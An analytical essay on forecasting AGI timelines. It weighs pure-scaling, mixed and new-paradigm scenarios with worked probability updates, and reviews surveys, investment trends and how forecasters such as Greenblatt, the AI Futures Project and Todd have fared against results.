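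The test has the same weakness as the worked example. It could do a lot to rule out a pure shift, but a success would leave the mixed scenario nearly as likely as before. Developers will have changed their methods many times before anybody completes a $10 billion run. If the resulting model generalises well, one forecaster can credit the money and another the new methods. Separating the two would mean spending $10 billion on outdated methods, which no company would do.

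A laboratory could help tell the scenarios apart by training one fixed recipe at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the full scale, then plotting each ability separately. An ability that rises steadily may keep improving with more scaling. One that stays at zero in all three runs may need a new method, although it might still appear at a larger scale.

A threshold set in dollars also represents more compute as prices fall. If a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year, a $10 billion run in 2029 will use 2.2 times as much compute as one in 2026. Outsiders might not know when a developer has crossed the threshold, since companies have little reason to publish what a run cost. They would also need tests that distinguish real generalisation from skilful recombination of the training data, and Sarma and colleagues call designing such tests a significant unsolved challenge.

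### Five signals

The table lists five signals and what a forecaster would expect to see in each scenario.

| Signal | Pure scaling | Mixed | Pure shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to compute with methods held fixed | Gains on nearly every ability | Gains on most abilities, while a few stay flat | Gains shrink, or stay close to the training data |
| Source of recent gains | Mostly compute and routine improvements | New methods and compute that each make the other more valuable | Narrow tuning that carries over to little else |
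| Missing abilities | Yield to notes, longer contexts and more training | Shrink, but return on longer or stranger tasks | Survive every workaround |
| Non-transformer systems at equal compute | Level or behind | Sometimes ahead, especially on a missing ability | Far ahead once the right one exists |
| Research effort and capital | Concentrated on larger runs | Spread over larger runs and new methods | Leaves large runs as their returns disappoint |

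The entries are tendencies. A mixed world could reach AGI while still using transformers, if the missing ingredient is a new training method. In a pure-shift world, investors could keep funding ever larger runs for years before noticing anything was wrong.

### Returns to compute

Outsiders almost never see compute change while methods stay the same, because each new product combines more compute with new data and new training techniques. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded from a sequence of such products that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. Its author had thought that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might already have produced an eight-hour time horizon, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, despite several runs much larger than GPT-4's. The later Redwood Research post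 expects another large increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly in pretraining, to bring large returns. Neither judgement rests on a comparison with methods held fixed, which helps explain how the outlook could change so much between the two posts.

Benchmarks add a second difficulty, because developers can train on problems like those in the test. Suppose a test would show strong gains 80 percent of the time even for a model that hadn't improved on unfamiliar tasks. The likelihoods in the worked example then rise from 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.94, 0.90 and 0.84. After seeing strong gains, the forecaster assigns about 42 percent to pure scaling, 40 to mixed and 19 to a pure shift, almost the same as before she saw the result.

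A saturated test can't show further gains, and new tests now saturate quickly. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 only six months after the test came out. Low scores are therefore also a weak basis for forecasting a long timeline. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites weak results on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 as a reason to think AGI won't be close even in 2030. AI's rapid progress on the harder successor has made that argument much weaker. A sceptic can always find or build another test that current models fail, so the existence of such a test is weak evidence about which scenario is true. How a failing score changes with compute is much stronger evidence.

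The choice of score can make steady scaling look like a breakthrough. If a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Small gains at each step therefore raise the score a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that some abilities that seem to appear abruptly improve smoothly when researchers score the probabilities a model assigns instead of counting only perfect answers. Newman also says that some of the breakthroughs he is looking for might come from gradual progress crossing an unnoticed threshold, in which case they would be evidence for pure scaling.

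### The source of recent gains

Even a laboratory with full access to its own records may struggle to tell whether a gain came from more compute or a new method. Suppose it tries an old and a new method, each with the old and the new amount of compute, and scores the four resulting models out of 100.

| | Old compute | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 48 | 75 |

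The total gain is 35 points. If the laboratory adds compute first, compute appears to contribute 10 points and the method 25. If it adds the method first, the method appears to contribute 8 and compute 27. Both accounts are correct, because the remaining 17 points appear only when the two are combined. The transformer and compute interacted in a similar way. A large interaction of this kind is the best evidence for a mixed scenario that a single experiment could produce.

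Outsiders usually see only the two models the company released, which scored 40 and 75, and they can't work out the other two scores from those. Secrecy biases the evidence towards pure scaling, because outsiders can see data centres being built but not unpublished training techniques, so they tend to credit the compute.

The software around a model can mislead in the same way. According to the 2026 Redwood Research post, fairly simple scaffolding should significantly improve performance on very large tasks. If a company made those improvements and launched a larger model on the same day, users could not tell how much each contributed.

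### Do transformers still lead?

An architecture that clearly beat the transformer would show that the field had found new foundations. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market about the bet on Manifold.

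Forecasters favour the transformer but differ on how strongly. Manifold traders put the probability at 56 percent in August 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave 98 percent in October 2025, up from 90 percent that February. The gap is odd, because Manifold's wording, "Transformer-like", is looser and should be easier to satisfy. The Metaculus question had only 19 forecasters and Manifold doesn't use real money, so neither number deserves much weight.

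A win for the transformer would do almost nothing to tell the scenarios apart. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a win at 98 percent under pure scaling, 95 percent in the mixed scenario and 90 percent under a pure shift. After a win, her probabilities for the three scenarios would move from 40, 40 and 20 percent to 41, 40 and 19. A loss would change them much more, to about 17 percent for pure scaling and 42 percent for each of the others.

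The transformer would probably lead for now even if something better existed. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, one trader bet on the transformer, reasoning that labs were unlikely to commit the resources for a large training run to a new architecture. Another trader, in the market on the Frankle–Rush wager, gave up a bet against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Both traders were forecasting where companies would put their effort, not which design is best.

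A fair test would compare architectures at equal compute and at several scales. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Suppose a new architecture gained on the transformer at the same rate, but was only half as efficient in a small experiment. It would be 1.2 times as efficient as the transformer with ten times the compute, and nearly 17 times with 10,000 times the compute. Researchers who looked only at the small experiment would discard it. It is also common to make the opposite mistake and favor an architecture that does well in small experiments but not at scale. Gwern, a writer who catalogued dozens of attempts to make attention more efficient, concluded in mid-2023 that each had drawbacks and that none had replaced standard transformers outside a few niches.

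In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that there is another architecture to find whose advantage over the transformer would be as large as the transformer's over the LSTM. Dubach adds that several of the transformer's worst properties, such as the quadratic growth of attention's compute with input length, are mathematical limits that engineering can't remove. These limits make a successor more attractive, but they don't show that AGI needs one, because a company with enough chips can supply the extra compute.

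Whether a successor counts as a transformer may depend on how somebody writes it down. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer?* counts a model if attention does most of the work of moving information between positions in the text. The rule includes linear attention, a cheaper variant, and excludes recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba. But the output of linear attention at position t is

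o_t = Σ (q_t · k_s) v_s,

where the sum runs over every position s up to t, and q, k and v are lists of numbers that the model computes from the text. The same output can be written as

o_t = S_t q_t, with S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ.

Linear attention can be written either as attention, with a sum over earlier positions, or as a recurrent network, with a running state S. Both forms give identical results, and many state-space models differ from linear attention mainly in letting the old state fade. A forecaster could therefore count the same system as evidence that scaling existing methods was enough or that a new paradigm was needed, depending on which description they use.

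A successor that still benefited from the earlier scaling would fit the mixed scenario, so the label matters less than it may seem.

### Where the money is going

Laboratories that reject the standard recipe can now raise large sums. Rojas (2026) reports in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* that Flapping Airplanes, which had no product or revenue, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that humans learn using 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. It says that closing the gap will take foundational changes, possibly including a replacement for gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters.

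In January 2026, Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for his company Core Automation. He wants models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. According to The Decoder, he left OpenAI because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there. He thinks current architectures can still improve but have limits.

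Money is also going into world models. LeCun left Meta to build them at his startup, AMI Labs, and still calls large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Former Google DeepMind researchers have a similar venture, Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). In October 2026, Inc. Russia reported that the chip company AMD planned to buy World Labs, another world-model company, for $8.2 billion in shares.

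The technical evidence behind these companies is still thin. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, a model based on LeCun's architecture, moved objects it had never seen before when told to. The robot did generalise, though within a short and specific task. The article also finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, as saying that AI is returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", which matches the mixed scenario.

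Rojas gives two totals for "neolabs", young companies organised around a research idea rather than a product. One is 29 companies with $23 billion in funding since June 2024, and the other is more than 40 companies with over $40 billion since the start of that year. Even the larger total averages about $16 billion a year. Sarma and colleagues put annual spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at over $300 billion, almost 20 times as much.

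Scaling gets more money partly because it costs more, so the funding gap doesn't show that investors think it is 20 times as likely to work. A large training run needs expensive chips, while a few dozen researchers can pursue a new idea for a small fraction of the price. Much of the infrastructure also serves existing customers and would be worth building even if AGI never came. Investors needn't be confident in an idea to accept a high valuation, either. If a company would be worth $200 billion if its idea worked, a 3 percent chance of success is enough to justify a price of $6 billion.

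The neolab totals are also a poor measure of funding for new paradigms. The list includes Thinking Machines Lab, whose annualized revenue had passed $100 million by September 2026. UA.News' *AI startup TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at a $7.5 bln valuation* describes a model that its makers say is not a large language model, although they built it on a transformer. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for a startup that aims to speed up science with AI, an aim compatible with any of the three scenarios. Buyers of world models include film studios and robotics firms that need simulations today.

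Flapping Airplanes is hard to classify. Alongside its ideas about learning, it is developing software that keeps graphics chips busy by running different kinds of work on them at once, which would help scaling as much as it would help any alternative. One of its founders told Bloomberg that even a 10 percent gain in performance from every chip would be worth a great deal. According to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, he also told TechCrunch that a model a million times more data-efficient would be roughly a million times easier to deploy in the economy. This seems far too strong, since a shortage of data is only one of the things that slow deployment.

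Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may spend on scaling because they fear falling behind a rival, whether or not they expect AGI soon. The companies that spend most also make many of the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm those forecasts. Yet Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, in a table whose ratings are supposed to reflect independence. A lower rating would fit the argument better. The most telling change in spending would be a large developer cutting its training runs to fund a different approach, because it would be accepting a disadvantage against its competitors.

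### Labels applied after the fact

People with opposite beliefs can both take the same model release as confirmation. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that the problems he had been describing for 25 years were still there, including a failure to follow the rules of chess. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, called the same model "very much on trend" and a very large improvement on GPT-4. Both claims can be true, because a model can improve at the usual rate and still keep an old weakness. One would expect this in a mixed world, but neither writer took the release as evidence for one.

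Opinion about timelines has swung just as easily. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says that short forecasts spread through the field in early 2025, fell out of favour later that year and returned in early 2026. It argues that AI itself became a bit more useful every month over the same period.

Forecasters can also credit the same success to either scaling or a new paradigm. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, gleem quotes Marcus as calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, as Marcus had urged for nearly a decade. On his reading, the missing paradigm has started to arrive. Somebody else could describe Astra as a language model that writes programs, and count the same behaviour as a success for scaling. Newman's list has a similar problem, because he expected that AI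 would need a breakthrough to use notes and to-do lists. Astra now keeps notes, but a forecaster who considers this an ordinary product feature will say that no breakthrough occurred.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by writing down the test and the likelihoods before she knows the result. For example, the test could be to give a model an unfamiliar job for three months, have independent judges measure how much it improves, and have the developer repeat the trial with a model trained by the same methods on ten times as much compute. She might decide in advance that a much larger improvement in the second trial is four times as likely under pure scaling as in the mixed scenario. If she considers only these two scenarios and starts with equal confidence in each, that result will raise her probability of pure scaling to 80 percent. She won't have to decide afterwards how to classify the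 system that produced it.

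## What have forecasters predicted for the mixed case, and how have they fared?

Forecasters are easy to score when they write down in advance what would change their minds, but few people do this for AGI. Many have published dates, but only the ones who have also said what they think AI still lacks have made a forecast about the mixed case.

### Surveys

The best-known survey about methods comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March, AAAI (2025) reported that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The result gives no date because the question was only about whether scaling would work. A researcher who expected a new kind of memory to produce AGI in 2029 would have given the same answer as one who expected a new theory of learning to produce it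 in 2060, or one who thought AGI was impossible.

It isn't clear how many people answered the question behind the 76 percent figure. The survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 percent, or about 147 people, answered those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions were also optional, the figure describes fewer than 475 people, perhaps those with the strongest opinions.

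Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the finding as being about large language models, although the question covered all current approaches. In the article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, argues that today's networks represent some concepts so inefficiently that they become huge lookup tables, which need enormous amounts of data and still have gaps. As evidence, he points out that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. Some respondents also cited GPT-5's absence as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it five months later.

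According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, over 60 percent of the researchers saw a role for symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and concepts, in any system approaching human-like reasoning. A system combining these methods with a very large neural network would fit the mixed scenario.

In other surveys, forecasters give dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting competitions). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, reports that the panel's median was 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026. Under LEAP's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a top-10-percent expert at 90 percent of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. According to the institute, the 2050 date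 assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, so her overall median would be later.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. In July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In 2020, they put AGI roughly 50 years away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

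The latest figures reported for Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competitive record, are doubtful. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the team gave AGI a 10 percent chance by 2026 and a 50 percent chance by 2041. A 10 percent chance within the year would be surprisingly high for a team whose median forecast is 15 years away. Samotsvety published an update in January 2023, and the article may have misdated older figures.

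These dates don't show how likely the forecasters think it is that AGI needs a new method, or how much later they would expect AGI if it does. The AAAI result can't provide this information, because different people answered a different question. A more useful survey would ask each person for the chance that AGI needs a substantial new method, and for a median date with and without that requirement.

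### Forecasters who expect both

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came close to forecasting the mixed case in December 2023. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) put a 70 percent chance on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware reaching AGI, meaning AI that can automate most cognitive labour, by 2040. He gave the other 30 percent to a world where language models and anything like them fail and the path to AGI is much longer. His forecast is a mixture of these two scenarios, and if he spread the 70 percent evenly over the years from 2024 to 2040, his median would be about 2035.

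Patel's 70 percent also covers more than pure scaling. He wrote the essay as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and much of it concerns whether models could learn from data they generate themselves. The Skeptic calculates that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 operations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. He adds that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can increase a model's underlying abilities. The Believer replies that if a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it can learn from that success and gradually solve the problem more often.

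Nine months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, trained in much the way the Believer had described. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 operations, a billionth of the Skeptic's figure, and in 2026 AI was solving open mathematical problems. The Skeptic's calculation assumed that the training method would stay the same, so it became obsolete when the method changed.

By June 2025, Patel's main concern was language models' lack of continual learning, the ability to learn on the job. About 18 months earlier, it had been a shortage of data. Patel (2025) called the models "magical" but thought it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them, and he didn't blame cautious managers for the slow adoption of AI in large companies.

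Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, is the usual source for the claim that AGI is a decade away. Wiblin (2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*) recounts that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, Karpathy tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. TechBullion describes the ten years as his estimate for AGI. If he meant agents that can do useful programming, he was wrong within months. The forecast runs until about 2035 if he meant AGI, and his change of mind about coding agents doesn't settle whether it is right.

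Demis Hassabis has spoken of needing one or two more breakthroughs, and TechBullion reports that in early 2026 he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50 percent. The chance depends heavily on whether the number is one or two. If, as assumed before, discoveries arrive at random about once every five years and take two years to scale up, AGI that needs one discovery has a 45 percent chance of arriving between the start of 2026 and the end of 2030. If it needs two in sequence, the chance is only 12 percent. To reach 50 percent with two, each discovery would have to take about 1.8 years on average. Hassabis may well expect his laboratory to work that quickly, especially if it has already started on both.

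According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever thinks an age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research with big computers has begun. Forecasters can't tell from this how long the research will take.

Sam Altman's 2026 bet on an undiscovered architecture is even weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats it as a retreat from Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman was talking about where he would look, with AI's help, for a "mega breakthrough". He could expect a much better architecture to exist without thinking that AGI needs it. The two statements are compatible if current methods would reach AGI slowly and the new architecture would reach it faster.

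### The forecasts on either side

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects much less delay. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government, in which it predicted "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering, which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. In 2023, Amodei predicted something resembling AGI in two to three years, so his expected date has moved about a year later. At Davos in January 2026, according to TechBullion, he said AGI was likely within a few years, possibly by 2027.

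The *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October by the investor Nathan Benaich, also predicts "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI, which will make the prediction hard to grade in a year. The report grades its past predictions annually. Of its ten predictions for the previous year, it rated two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have mostly made claims about methods. LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that human-level AI won't come "just by scaling LLMs". He hopes to combine a model that learns how the world works by observing it with a system that learns by acting. The system could use the model to simulate actions before choosing one, so it would need less trial and error. Marcus has long held that AGI needs new architectures, and he notes that scaling hasn't led to AGI. That is true, but even if scaling were eventually going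 to produce AGI, it would be true every year until then.

LeCun's claim is compatible with AGI in 2030 if someone develops his alternative quickly. His October 2024 estimate of several years to a decade or more was a medium timeline, so he was much closer to Hassabis on dates than on methods. Marcus's argument includes no date. Testing either man's view of methods would require seeing how AGI was built, or at least seeing a specific ability appear without the ingredient he considers necessary.

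### How Greenblatt changed his forecast

Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published his reasoning for a revised forecast of when AI research and development would be fully automated, which could happen before AGI. He cut the chance of this happening by the start of 2029 from 25 percent to 15 percent, but only lowered the chance by the start of 2033 from 50 percent to 45 percent.

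In the argument Redwood Research published, the forecaster expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years. He thought fully automating research engineering would probably take around two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. Adding these together gives roughly mid-2032, which fits his 45 percent probability of reaching that point by the start of 2033.

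Greenblatt thought that most ways of reaching full automation before 2028 would involve a fairly large breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. His short timelines were therefore mostly mixed scenarios, while steady scaling led to full automation in the early 2030s. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people who think breakthroughs are necessary have longer timelines.

The horizon then grew faster than he expected. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 was about 3.6 hours. With a doubling time of 170 days, the best model would have reached about ten hours by April 2026, but Globaia reported about 17. That figure implies a doubling time of about 108 days, although METR's measurements are unreliable for horizons this long. The faster growth counts against his forecast of the pace. It also counts somewhat against the idea that a faster pace would need a new discovery, because no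 breakthrough is generally agreed to have caused it.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has largely replaced the word AGI in its own work with more specific milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher, which removes an AI project's need for human researchers. It comes after the automated coder and before AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

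In December 2025, the group's new model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder, in about 2032. The old model had predicted 2027 or 2028. The change came more from better modelling than from new evidence. About two years of the delay came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The old model had neglected diminishing returns to research, and a programming error had exaggerated how much early systems would help.

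Kokotajlo also expected progress to slow within a year or two, because he favoured the catch-up explanation for the acceleration since 2024. Progress had not slowed by late 2026.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, this means that AI multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and other causes by about 1.15. Across METR's whole range, AI would have multiplied the pace by between 1.2 and 2.4.

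| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | 10 percent by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median of 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent before 2029 |
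| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal |

The November change depends heavily on one estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would overturn the main conclusion. If METR is right, AI was already helping much more than the group had assumed in its corrected model. The corrections were reasonable, but they moved that part of the forecast in the wrong direction.

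Press reports often ignore the difference between these milestones. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Like earlier reporters, Voss mistook Kokotajlo's old most likely year, 2027, for a median. Kokotajlo's early 2026 median for AI matching top experts was 2030, not 2034. The article was also out of date, because his August forecast had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A month after the article appeared, the group moved its dates much earlier.

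### Forecasts compared with results

The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to AGI timelines. In October, he looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

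| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
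| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently solved in September 2026, but not yet formally validated |

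Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, but he gives two reasons why he was still too cautious. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 percent to 4 takes as long as a later rise from 10 percent to 20, but the later rise looks five times as large.

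Todd chose which results to discuss, so the comparison isn't a random sample of forecasts, and he had publicly argued that AGI could well arrive by 2030. Most of the large misses are in mathematics and programming, where a program or a mathematician can check the answers. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or GDP. His $225 billion forecast for revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

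Another group of forecasters did much better over a single year. Epoch AI reported that their median forecasts for 2025 were close on several tests, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test where progress exceeded the forecast by 20 percentage points. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent. Epoch AI called this fairly close based on a result of 66.3, but later corrected the result to 72.6, doubling the error.

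The difference probably comes partly from who was asked and when. Some of Todd's forecasts ran for 16 months or more, so a mistaken growth rate had longer to compound than in the one-year forecasts. If a quantity doubles every four months and a forecaster expects it to double every seven, her estimate will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after a year and 3.3 after 16 months.

An earlier Open Philanthropy study examined AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The study's author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. By 2026, forecasters were underestimating AI revenue as well, so their errors may change direction from one period to the next.

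### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it describes events month by month. Its authors assessed it in February 2026 and found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Todd cites a later estimate by the group that put progress at 70 to 90 percent of that pace. He ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, even though many readers had considered it extreme. An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would occur in April 2028 at two-thirds of the pace, or between about mid-2027 and early 2028 at 70 to 90 percent.

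Even this aggressive scenario was too slow in some parts, so one overall grade hides errors in opposite directions. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speed-up in research is five months ahead of the scenario, if METR has measured it correctly.

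The grade also covers only capabilities and events up to now, so it can't yet show whether the later steps will follow. The scenario's most important claim is that automated research will quickly produce whatever AI still lacks, and progress at 80 percent of the expected speed in the first 18 months is only indirect evidence for that.

### Errors about pace and errors about mechanism

A forecaster can misjudge how fast AI will improve, what will cause the improvement, or both, and the two errors have different consequences for the mixed scenario. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low mainly because he misjudged the pace, since he had expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering and better agent software all to keep working. Patel's Skeptic misjudged the cause when he doubted that reinforcement learning could add new abilities.

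The coding agents of late 2025 are the clearest recent case of a prediction that was wrong about how progress would happen. Wiblin recalls that prominent critics had expected useful agents to need continual learning, a hundredfold gain in reliability or a major change of architecture. He saw no progress on supposed blockers such as continual learning and world models, yet programmers began delegating substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5. His best explanation is that more data, compute and reinforcement learning made mistakes less likely at each step until the agents could complete long tasks.

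This is good evidence that useful coding agents didn't need continual learning. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the projects were well specified and programmers could check the results. AI managers in experimental shops and cafés also improved, but Wiblin describes the change as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody has a measure of whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, a question Wiblin considers one of the most important still open in forecasting.

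Wiblin's own forecast moved by about a year. In July 2026, he thought that full automation of AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but that there was still a real chance of a much slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. He gives four reasons for keeping the later dates:

- Automating AI research may require a much wider range of skills than coding.
- Models may lack crucial abilities that current methods can't easily train, such as learning from few examples or original insight.
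- Training on tasks with checkable answers may do little for other kinds of work.
- Even fully automated research may speed up progress only modestly if there isn't enough compute for experiments.

The second and third reasons are about mechanism, and faster benchmark gains in mathematics and programming would do little to settle either. Wiblin can therefore admit that he underestimated the pace and still consider a medium timeline possible.

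### Does underestimating benchmarks discredit an AGI date?

So far, we can check mostly the shortest AGI forecasts. According to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. His first prediction failed, but a forecast of AGI by 2045 can't fail in the same way for another 19 years. Even for short forecasts, a single uneventful year is only weak evidence against them if they are properly hedged. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 9 percent chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. If a sceptic had given 1 percent and nothing of the kind happens, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.99/0.91, or less than 1.1.

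Benchmark forecasts resolve much sooner than AGI forecasts, but their relevance to a forecaster's AGI date depends on how she arrived at it. Greenblatt bases his date partly on the growth of time horizons. His estimate of four years to reliable month-long tasks amounts to about 8.6 doublings at 170 days each. If the horizon at 80 percent reliability doubled every 108 days instead, the same progress would take about two and a half years. Unless something else changed, his date for automated research should then move about a year and a half earlier.

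A forecaster who thinks AGI also needs a discovery may have little reason to move her date when scaling goes faster than expected. In the earlier mixed scenario, the median for AGI was about 2034.5. If the compute were ready in 2028 instead of 2030, the median wouldn't change, because the missing discovery would still be the likely cause of the delay. She could have badly underestimated progress on every benchmark that depends on scaling and still have a reasonable AGI forecast.

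One surprise that should change a forecaster's mind is a supposed blocker disappearing without any new discovery. Suppose she has listed several abilities that she thinks need a new method, but has no idea how reliable her judgement is. Laplace's rule of succession gives her a 50 percent chance of being right about the first one tested. If AI acquires that ability through ordinary scaling, her chance of being right about the next falls to a third, and after two such failures it falls to a quarter. Patel's data shortage and the critics' doubts about coding agents failed in roughly this way, although they came from different people and only some were explicit predictions.

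The other is evidence that AI is bringing discoveries forward. In the same mixed scenario, halving the average wait for the discovery would make her median almost three years earlier, even if she had been right that AGI needed it. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is relevant, but to use it a forecaster would have to know how much of the gain came from finding new methods rather than from carrying out existing plans more quickly.
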